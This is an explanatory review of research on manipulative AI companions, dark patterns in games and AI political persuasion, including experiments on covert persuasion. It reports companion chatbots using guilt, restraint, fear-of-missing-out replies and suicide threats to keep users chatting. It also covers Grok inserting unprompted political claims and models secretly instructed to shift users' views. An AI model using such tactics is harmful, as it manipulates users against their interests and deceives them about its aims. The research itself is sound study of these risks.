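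Niknejad and colleagues tried to measure how common dark patterns are, using ratings from a website where players report them. Of the 1,496 mobile games with at least one rating, about 89% had a reported dark pattern and 161 had none. The true share with dark patterns could be much lower, because most of the more than 52,000 games on the site were unrated, and people who visit a website about dark patterns are more likely to rate a game that has annoyed them.

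### The cases against Fortnite and Genshin Impact

Better evidence that players lost money comes from two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. In December 2022, Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, agreed to pay $520 million, including a $275 million penalty over children's privacy and $245 million in refunds to players, a sum that King and colleagues call record-breaking. The FTC said that Fortnite's confusing button layout led players to buy things by accident, for instance while waking the game from sleep mode or trying to preview an item. It also said that children could run up charges without a parent's approval, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

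In January 2025, HoYoverse, the publisher of Genshin Impact, agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations that it had misled players about their chances of winning rare prizes from loot boxes and how much those prizes were likely to cost. Players had to change money into one virtual currency, and that into others, before they could open a box, so few would have known what each attempt cost in dollars. The FTC also alleged that the company had collected children's personal information without their parents' consent. The settlement restricts how HoYoverse can sell loot boxes to younger players.

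Both companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, and HoYoverse disputed many of them. The harm in both cases was unwanted or uninformed spending. A player can make an accidental purchase without believing anything new, so these cases provide little evidence about whether a game could change a player's opinions.

### When a character makes the appeal

Games can also use characters to sell things. Adopt Me!, a Roblox game, has more than 50 NPCs, and nine of them mention something players can buy. King and colleagues showed clips from the game to 259 adults and asked whether each clip contained deceptive design and why. They derived six categories from the answers, including "emotional interpersonal persuasion". The respondents only watched the clips, so the survey measured what people find objectionable, not whether the characters led players to buy anything.

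Players can ignore a shop button without seeming rude, but many people feel they should answer a character. An AI character can also respond to the player's reason for leaving and try a different appeal if the first one fails. People often announce that they are about to go, which gives the operator a useful cue. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations in logs from three chatbots, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

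They then collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before sending a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Only the apps' replies were real, although the abstract calls these "real farewells".

Two of the researchers classified the replies. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a wellness companion, but 37.4% of the replies from the other five apps were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The abstract of the latest version still gives an overall figure of 43%, which doesn't match these rates.

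Chai's position is surprising, since the company had experimented with selecting replies for engagement years earlier. Perhaps the replies that keep people talking mid-chat differ from those that stop them leaving. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative replies came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

### Which goodbyes kept people talking

The researchers sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them on 1,161 American adults in the fifteen-minute chats with Jessie. When a participant said goodbye, Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply, and a prominent button for ending the conversation appeared. Participants could also continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated, among other things, whether they would consider giving up an app that talked like this.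 The table combines the results of both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Would consider quitting the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | – | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
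| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

The sixth tactic, continuing the conversation as if the user hadn't said goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. People who only read the replies saw a cooler neutral reply, "Okay. That's all for now."

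All five tactics kept people in the chat longer than a neutral goodbye did. The Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reported that engagement rose as much as 14-fold, based on the number of messages people sent after a fear-of-missing-out reply. The multiple is large mainly because people sent an average of only 0.23 messages after a neutral goodbye, which means at least three-quarters of them sent none. The fear-of-missing-out reply also kept people in the chat about six times as long, an extra 82 seconds.

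Part of the increase in messages also came from how the tactic worked. Jessie could speak only when the user wrote something, so anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to send at least one message. A friend at the door might say the same words without manipulating anyone, if there really were one more thing to say, but they become a trick when a companion has nothing in particular to add and uses them to keep someone from leaving.

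### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt seemed to explain why people stayed. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply on all three measures (time, messages and words). With all five tactics, anger was associated with more messages and words but not more time, which is consistent with people sending quick retorts. These explanations are less certain than the effects, because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the emotions, and participants rated their feelings from memory.

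The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. Roughly three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite, 31% were curious and 15% reacted negatively, and some fit more than one description. Messages that described physically restraining the user drew the most hostility, including the reply "Are you threatening me?", but one person whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm suggested meeting again "after 8:00 pm EST".

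So most people who wrote back still intended to leave, and the companion had only delayed them.

The artificial setting could have made the effects larger or smaller than in real use. The researchers told participants when to say goodbye, so nobody was leaving because they had something else to do. Many probably wanted to finish a paid task, but they had also just read that they could keep chatting as long as they liked.

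### Five minutes was enough

A further experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the fear-of-missing-out reply works better once people know the companion. Half talked to Jessie for five minutes before saying goodbye and half for fifteen. In each half, some got the fear-of-missing-out reply and the rest got a neutral one. The manipulative reply again had a large effect, but the length of the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how long people stayed or how much they wrote. Enjoyment was about the same after either reply, but curiosity was 15 to 18 points higher, out of 100, after the manipulative one.

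A companion can therefore keep people in a conversation even if they aren't deeply attached to it, because a hint at a secret is enough even from a stranger. A company could use the tactic on new users, on people who treat the app as a toy, or in a game where the player has only just met the character.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of attachment. Fifteen minutes is too short for anyone to become deeply attached, so neither group had much of a relationship with the companion. Curiosity is also the motive least likely to depend on a relationship. The researchers didn't run the same test on appeals such as "I need you", which De Freitas expects to work better on attached users.

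### The most effective tactic was the least resented

Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics. People who read the restraint and neglect replies were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it than those who read a neutral goodbye. After the earlier experiment, a participant posted a screenshot of Jessie's reply on Reddit, where other people called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive". One compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

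The fear-of-missing-out reply, however, kept people longest without making them significantly more inclined to quit or complain. They rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but apparently didn't mind much. A company that watched only engagement and complaints would probably keep using it. But these ratings came from people who had read two lines from an imaginary app, and someone who heard "one more thing" every night might tire of it. Awareness may also help people leave, since HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a notice for a talk by De Freitas, says that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

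### Romantic companions over months

Jessie's conversations lasted minutes, but Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied relationships that had lasted from a month to two years. They interviewed 16 people in seven countries who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek.

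Several companions pushed the relationship forward. One wrote an essay for a user and thanked "my human partner" at the end, which led to a romance. Others asked for reassurance. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a student mentioned being tired of studying, his companion asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

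Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for interface designs that get people to act for the product's benefit instead of their own by exploiting their impulse to build and maintain relationships. The idea is older than chatbots and also covers pop-ups that make people feel they are letting someone down by declining an offer. But a companion app can keep up the pressure for months and refer to things that matter to the user.

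The pattern can affect spending as well as time. One participant's AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. The app limited her free messages each day, and she said arguments used them up quickly, "and then you have to pay for more". This resembles a game that makes a level frustrating and then sells a way past it. Her account doesn't show that the company planned the arguments, since a model could have learned jealous quarrels from romantic fiction.

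A few of the stories concern life outside the app. One companion told a woman not to wear a dress to a party. Another recommended a Hunan restaurant to a woman who felt lonely on a trip, claiming to have eaten there with colleagues. She knew the story was invented, but she later found the restaurant. Nothing suggests that anyone paid for the recommendation, but a paid one could have looked the same to her.

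A study of this kind can show that such behaviour occurs on several platforms and what it is like to live with. Chen and Hiniker saw some of the messages, so they didn't have to rely entirely on participants' memories. But the study had only 16 participants, some of whom were approached because they had posted about their relationships online, so it can't show how common the behaviour is. Participants also chose which excerpts to share, and dramatic moments are easier to remember than dull ones. Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether a plea for love made anyone stay. Chen and Hiniker conclude that the companions "are designed to hold onto their users", but users' accounts and chats are weak evidence of what designers intended.

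### A possessive character

Some people want a jealous lover in a story, just as some people want the game Painstation to hurt them. If a user picks a character described as possessive and he sulks when she mentions another man, this isn't a dark pattern by Zagal and colleagues' definition, because she consented to it.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a different experience. Her companion, created by another user, was based on a character from a book she didn't know. He seemed like a gentleman at first, but later he insulted her, and when she tried to break up with him he threatened to kill himself. She hadn't knowingly agreed to any of this, and it frightened her enough to put her off AI relationships. The company may not have intended this behavior, but a definition that ignores intent would still count it as a dark pattern if it served to keep her in the relationship against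 her own interests.

Even informed consent has limits. Someone who enjoys a jealous scene hasn't agreed to a struggle every time she wants to go to bed. A reasonable test is whether the character stops when she steps out of the story and says she really is leaving. Another participant repeatedly asked her companion to stop turning every conversation towards sex, and he replied that it was part of his nature. A character's personality doesn't justify ignoring the user, because the company can let her overrule it.

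This also affects how to read the survey of companion apps. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random. Some may have been possessive by design, so a line such as "No, you're not going" could be faithful role-play. That can't explain Replika's 31%, since Replika is presented as a single supportive companion.

### A sad farewell in a game

Suppose a game ends with the player sailing away from an island while an old lighthouse keeper, whom she has come to know over twenty hours of play, waves until he is out of sight. She cries. The scene evokes some of the same feelings as "Please don't leave", but the story is over, so it doesn't hold her back from anything, and the sadness is part of what she wanted from the game.

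It would be different if the keeper wept every time she tried to quit for the night. A designer might have a good artistic reason for this, such as making the player feel the weight of leaving someone alone, and players may accept it if they understand that reason. *When AI Deceives* (2026), a study of reviews of role-playing games, found that positive reviews were least common when deception was ambiguous and players took it for a bug or unfairness. Reviews improved when the deception was strong enough for players to recognise it as storytelling or an opponent's tactics. But the study cautions that this doesn't necessarily mean players like being deceived, and a good review doesn't show that a design is in the player's interest.

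Suppose the company then tests the game with and without the weeping, finds that players stay four minutes longer with it, and keeps it for that reason. The designer's motive was artistic and the company's was commercial, so asking about intent would give two answers for the same scene. It is more useful to ask whether the player can leave easily, whether she would mind if she knew why the company kept the scene, and whether she regrets the extra time. The company has profited from a good scene if the keeper weeps once and she is glad to have seen it, but even a beautifully written scene has become a dark pattern if he weeps every night and she keeps losing sleep because of it.

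## Whether data, closeness and repeated contact make AI more persuasive

A companion app can keep someone chatting longer without changing her mind. To measure persuasion, researchers usually pay people to discuss a set subject with a chatbot and ask for their opinions before and after. They then compare the change with that in a control group that chatted about something unrelated. The conversation lasts about ten minutes, and participants have no prior relationship with the chatbot. These experiments show how persuasive AI already is without a long record of the user or a bond with her. They therefore provide a baseline for the argument's third premise, that such knowledge or attachment makes AI more persuasive.

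### Persuasion by a stranger

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. On a scale from 0 to 100, the conversations moved participants' agreement with a statement an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side. With GPT-4o, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and about two-fifths of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle et al., 2025), however, found that interacting with an AI was little more persuasive than reading one generic message.

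*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. All argued for positions on British policy by text, and the people they argued with didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The researchers offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
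|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions and had chosen the issues. For the coaching, they spent eight hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. No human persuader did better than the AI's average.

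AI also compares well with ordinary campaigning. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested whether Americans would support lower, in-state college fees for illegal immigrants. Support rose by 20 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot and by 13.5 after a short campaign video. But the video took a minute at most, and a campaign can show it to people who would never agree to debate a chatbot.

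### The value of many claims

The most effective strategy that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested was telling the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as skilled canvassers do, worked less well than the instruction just to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

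The AI may have beaten the coached debaters because it made more checkable claims. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead disappeared.

A companion that sends short, chatty texts would face a similar limit, since few people want a long list of policy facts from a virtual partner. But the restricted AI was still as persuasive as an elite debater who had trained for the task.

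In the same experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to invent information, it didn't seem to become more persuasive. The greater danger is that a model pushed to produce many claims will make more mistakes. With the settings they estimated would be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

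Chen, Kalla and Le's results complicate this explanation. They gave newer models the same instruction to use facts, and it did not make them more persuasive overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect nearly halved, from 20 percentage points to 11. In their transcripts, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion, while urging people to do something specific, such as calling a representative, had a strong one. The change of opinion could have come first, because a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a phone call to someone it is already persuading. Limiting how quickly and how much an AI can write also affects more than the facts it gives. People felt less understood by the restricted AI and enjoyed the conversation less, although their ratings of its arguments fell further.

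A high density of claims probably explains much of AI's advantage over people who type slowly, but it doesn't make every model more persuasive. A model can be very persuasive without knowing or befriending the person it is talking to.

### What personal data add

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information to make AI more persuasive. They gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age, gender and party. They also trained a reward model, like the ones companies use to predict users' approval, to pick the reply most likely to persuade that particular person. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

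Akbulut and colleagues summarise work by Matz and others in which ChatGPT wrote messages to match people's personality or political outlook. These messages influenced people significantly more than generic ones, including in how much they were willing to pay or donate. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites an experiment by Salvi and others in which a model given a few personal details argued more persuasively than humans did.

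These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. A single message can't respond to its reader, so knowing about her in advance helps the writer a lot. In a conversation, she soon explains what she thinks, and even a model without a profile can adapt its next reply, so a profile adds less. Some of the results that Matz and others reported were also ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, not measures of whether it changed opinions. Comparing a well-informed AI with a human tests the AI and its data together, so it doesn't show how much of the AI's success comes from the data.

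The profiles in the largest study contained little detail, however. A companion might know that a user dreads phoning her brother because of their mother's house, which would be more useful in an argument about inheritance tax than her age and party. Nobody seems to have tested whether years of such details make AI more politically persuasive. In Google DeepMind's five-day trial, people were at first less willing to take advice from chatbots told to personalise their replies, so using personal details clumsily could make AI less persuasive.

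These experiments also didn't test using personal data to decide whom to approach and when, which may be its best use. The researchers chose the topic and timing, and the model generated only the wording. An operator could, for example, bring up unemployment benefits with someone who has just lost her job. The small effect of personalised wording doesn't show that this kind of targeting would fail.

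Data about which conversations have worked on other people may be more useful for persuasion than data about the person being persuaded. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations with known effects on opinion, then used it to choose the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn, much as Chai had chosen replies to keep people talking. This method added 2.3 points to the persuasiveness of open models, about five times the gain from personalisation, and made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. The gain for leading commercial models was only about 0.6 points. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the comparison with expert humans, doesn't allow researchers to share most of the transcripts, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used to train more persuasive models.

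### What closeness adds

Much of the evidence on closeness is about a warm manner, which a stranger can also have. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which warm, competent chatbots were better at getting people to donate to charity, and other work in which warmth made people more inclined to accept an AI's answer when they were unsure. In the comparison between human and AI persuaders, humans who took a personal approach, relying mainly on stories, their partner's values or careful listening, changed opinions no more than those who relied on facts.

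Sasaki and Inaba tested something closer to acquaintance, though the contact lasted only a few minutes. They recruited 480 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and had an AI persuader urge each of them to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second chatbot, Yuu, joined as a fellow listener and began by raising doubts.

| Group | Small talk with Yuu beforehand | Yuu's reaction to the argument |
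|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Came round halfway through |
| B | No | Came round halfway through |
| C | Yes | Stayed unconvinced |
| D | Yuu absent | – |

The small talk was five exchanges about exercise, sleep or cleaning. When Yuu came to agree with the persuader, people who had chatted with Yuu first changed their attitude by 0.43 points more on a five-point scale than those who hadn't (group A compared with group B). But they didn't change significantly more than people who had faced the persuader alone (group D). When Yuu chatted with people first and then stayed unconvinced, they changed less than group D.

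The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the idea that closeness helps a persuader. Participants got to know a fellow listener, Yuu, but not the persuader. Small talk made Yuu's agreement more influential, but adding Yuu brought no clear benefit overall. No group met an unconvinced Yuu without small talk, so the experiment can't show whether small talk also made Yuu's doubts more damaging. Healthy eating is also an easy subject because few people oppose it. Still, the design would suit a game, where a friendly companion could listen beside the player while another character makes the speech.

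No published experiment appears to have tested whether a companion can change what people already attached to it think about topics outside the relationship. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues comes close in some respects, but its published results cover attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not political persuasion. In the comparison with expert humans, every participant was talking to a stranger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, so AI's lead over the experts might not hold against a participant's friend. A companion might share that advantage if users treat it as a friend, but might not if they regard it as a pleasant fiction.

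Researchers could test this directly by recruiting consenting people who have used a companion for months and assigning half of them to discuss a policy with it. The other half would discuss the same policy with an unfamiliar chatbot running on the same model with the same instructions. Any difference between the two groups' opinions afterwards would be good evidence of what the relationship adds, although the effects of shared memories would be hard to separate from those of affection.

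### Changing minds and getting people to act

Campaigns may care more about whether people sign, give or vote than about what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to seek support from 14,779 British adults, each for one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and enter their name and email address. In the second of two experiments, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

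The conversations that changed opinions most did not tend to produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Neither correlation could be distinguished from chance. With so few conditions, the experiments could easily have missed a modest relationship, particularly as all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, from 16 to 24 points. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. A mixture of all the strategies produced the most signatures, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act.

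One reason is that opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

This matters for companion apps because getting sympathetic users to act may be easier than converting opponents. An app might already have data showing that a user cares about animal welfare but never acts on it. It would need only a well-timed suggestion and perhaps a reminder the next day, not a dense argument.

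However, the actions in these experiments took little time or money. In the comparison with professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised the average gift by 21p and the canvassers raised it by 7p. When the researchers offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on giving. None of these experiments measured votes, and people may be much more careful with their own savings than with a small bonus.

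### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in the experiments so far were given a subject to discuss. In ordinary use, a persuader has to wait for the subject to come up or raise it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Grok had plenty of users, but these conversations gave it no reason to raise the subject, and the result was a scandal.

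Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the argument's fourth premise, that a platform gets such occasions, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a daily news digest, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants who already used another AI could bring over a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, participants used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, and their trust in it rose slightly.

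The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The other two groups used the assistant without this instruction. At the end, each person in one of these two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

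Basic income was a favourable topic for the persuader because most Americans have heard little about it from politicians, so their views are probably not fixed, and because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs, money and automation. The assistant was instructed to add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". If the assistant's closing paragraph forced the subject in, another model deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

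Even so, only a third of the covert group had come across basic income after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had come across basic income at least once, and it came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
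|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical number of words about basic income in a conversation | 54 | 212 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The covert effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero on the full scale, but not on the question about $1,500 a month, where the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 1.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.7. One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hints.

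### Rare occasions and weak hints

The shortage of occasions explains only part of this gap. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only people who heard the argument, the average effect on them was about

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

which is still only a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The hints themselves must therefore have been weak. A sentence or two about basic income in an answer about a household budget gives the user little to think about, and she probably cares more about the budget.

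More hints didn't make the AI more persuasive either. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would provide for the argument. The third with the most predicted openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. Even they heard it fewer than twice on average, so this doesn't show what twenty or fifty hints would do.

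A smaller experiment during the first four weeks suggests that a hidden slant works better when people are already discussing the subject. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so it didn't have to raise the topic itself. It secretly took a favourable view of social media with half of them, and their opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations. Three weeks later, the shift was 0.10.

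Some users noticed the campaign about basic income. The covert group was slightly more likely than people who had the ordinary assistant throughout to say that their assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't use it any less during the experiment, but they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week. People may be less alert in other settings. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements as no less likeable and no more convincing than a neutral one. The researchers take this as a sign that participants were unaware of the influence, although someone can notice that a chatbot has an agenda and still like it.

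These results count against the common fear that a company could change its users' politics by quietly adding a line to a chatbot's instructions. The researchers picked an easy subject, tested the instruction on real conversations and added features to create more chances to raise the subject. Most political subjects would offer fewer chances. Immigration came up in 0.3% of the conversations on their platform and abortion in 0.04%, compared with 1.8% for economic problems. A company could make its chatbot push harder, but more users would notice.

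### Whether repetition adds up

Even strong effects fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked people for their opinions again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A campaign that gets only one conversation with each voter would have to hold it shortly before the vote, but a companion could repeat its case every week, so it matters whether repetition renews the effect, strengthens it or bores people.

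Velez and colleagues asked all participants about basic income each week and found no sign that their opinions were gradually shifting. This is the best evidence so far against a slow build-up of persuasion, but the participants heard the argument only a few times, if at all. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the study ended because the effect was so small, so it is also unknown how long the much larger effect of the overt conversation lasted.

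Repeated contact may make AI more persuasive indirectly, by making people more willing to take advice. In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, willingness to act on the chatbot's suggestions rose by about 0.08 points a day on a seven-point scale, with or without personalisation. The increase was small, and the advice was about users' own relationships, which they had come to discuss. In the basic-income experiment, covert persuasion had a larger estimated effect on people who already trusted the assistant (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the rest), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

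*Talk2AI* (2026) provides data that could help settle whether persuasion accumulates over repeated conversations. It contains more than 30,000 conversation turns from 770 Italian adults who had persuasive conversations with AI in four waves, along with their personality profiles and their reports of how much each session persuaded them.

### What a companion could do differently

The assistant in the eight-week experiment had to wait for someone to mention money or work, but a companion can send the first message. An ordinary message from a companion, such as "I keep thinking about what you said about your rent", leads easily to housing policy. De Freitas and colleagues showed that a companion can prolong a conversation with a well-chosen line, but they did not show that it can use the extra time to change the subject.

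A companion can also have opinions. An assistant that volunteers a view on basic income sounds faulty or biased, but a character with no views would be dull. Velez and colleagues took messages that had led to a covert hint, had a model answer them again under the overt instructions, and scored both replies with software that predicts which answers people will like. When the overt reply raised basic income, the covert one scored higher 80% of the time. This may be because a political remark interrupts a user who wants help with a task such as a spreadsheet, but people chatting with a companion often have no task to interrupt.

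Users also invite a companion's opinion when they ask for advice, such as whether to lend a cousin money, leave their church or vote. If the companion's answer has a hidden slant, the situation is more like the experiment on social media, where the slant had some effect, than the one on basic income.

These differences suggest that closeness might do more to start conversations than to strengthen each argument. One overt conversation with a stranger moved support for basic income payments by 21 percentage points, but the researchers had to pay people to have it. If a companion's user would happily talk politics for a quarter of an hour unpaid, the companion wouldn't need the bond to make its arguments more persuasive. It is unknown whether many users would do so. Most people don't bring up politics much with chatbots, and some presumably use companions to get away from it.

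A user's relationship with a companion can also make persuasion harder. If a companion that had never mentioned politics suddenly started talking about tax, it might seem like a different character, as Replika's companions did after the update. An operator could avoid this by giving a character firm opinions from the start, but people would then tend to choose characters they already agreed with, leaving fewer users to persuade. Such a character might still get these users to sign a petition or vote, since AI's effect on action was greatest among people who already supported the cause.

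## How games change attitudes, and what AI characters add

Game designers decide what happens in the world the player explores, so they can introduce a subject themselves, whereas the assistant in the basic-income experiment had to wait for it to come up. Designers can also make an argument without any character stating it, and did so long before language models could write dialogue.

### Arguments made of rules

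The game designer Ian Bogost uses the term "procedural rhetoric" for persuasion through processes. In a game, the designer writes rules that represent how something in the world works, and players learn the designer's claim about it by finding out what succeeds and what fails (Bogost, 2008, *The Rhetoric of Video Games*).

His main example is The McDonald's Videogame, a satire by the Italian art collective Molleindustria. The player runs a fast-food company, from the pasture to the head office. Selling more burgers takes more cattle, which need more land than the few fields available. To get more land, the player can bribe a local governor to hand over people's cropland, or bulldoze rainforest. Overused fields turn barren, which angers environmentalists. Growth hormones fatten cows faster, but health campaigners object. Destroying diseased cattle is safer but leaves less meat to sell. Lobbying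 and bribes keep most of the critics quiet, and a player who refuses all of these methods can't keep the business going for long.

The player concludes that fast food depends on corruption after trying to run the company honestly and failing, without any character having to say so. This can feel like a discovery, but it follows from numbers the designers chose and isn't evidence about the real McDonald's. If the designers had made land plentiful and hormones useless, an honest company would have prospered and the game would have supported the opposite claim.

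Players don't always draw the intended conclusion, either. In an essay for *Persuasive Gaming in Context* (de la Hera, Jansz and colleagues, 2021), Bogost recalls that some of his students came away feeling sorry for the executives, whose job seemed so hard. The game scholar Miguel Sicart objects more broadly that players make their own decisions and so create an experience the designer can't fully control.

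Political parties have used the method too. In 2004, Republicans in the Illinois House commissioned a game from Bogost about their policies on issues such as medical malpractice lawsuits. He predicted that by 2008 every candidate for major office would have a PlayStation-quality game. Instead, campaigns turned to online video and then to Facebook data. Bogost now says that far more people thought about his persuasive games than played them.

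### Stories, roles and rewards

Games can also persuade as films do, by making people care about a character, but in a game the player makes the character's choices. *Investigating the Effects of a Persuasive Digital Game* (2018) describes Against All Odds, in which the player flees a country after a military coup. The player has two minutes to pack a bag. The secret police want the player to sign declarations of support for the regime, and later the player has to decide whether to leave an injured friend on a mountain path. If the player refuses to sign or stays with the friend, the character dies or goes to prison and the player has to replay the level.

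*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) reviews several theories of why stories might persuade. People may choose an entertaining story even if they would avoid a speech with the same message. While absorbed in the story, they may be less inclined to argue with its message. They may also imitate characters who do well.

Rewards are a more direct method. In 2002 the US Army released America's Army, a free shooting game meant to help with recruitment, and over a million people registered within six months. Players earn points for completing missions, and enough points raise their Honor score. The game jails players who shoot at the drill sergeant, and repeat offenders can lose the character they have built up. Bogost points out that the missions have no political context, so players gain honour without learning what the fighting is for. Such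 rewards affect how people play, but someone who obeys orders to protect a score doesn't necessarily admire the army.

### How much attitudes change

Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023), in *Video games and attitude change*, combined the results of many studies of games with stories. They expressed the effects as *g*, which is roughly

(average for players − average for the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

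with a small correction for studies with few participants. Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to combine studies that used different scales.

The effect on explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, was *g* = 0.24. At that size, the average player would be closer to the game's message than about 59% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the game had no effect. The effect on implicit attitudes, the automatic associations that researchers usually infer from reaction times, was *g* = 0.36. Implicit attitudes changed more when people played longer and when the game gave meaningful feedback.

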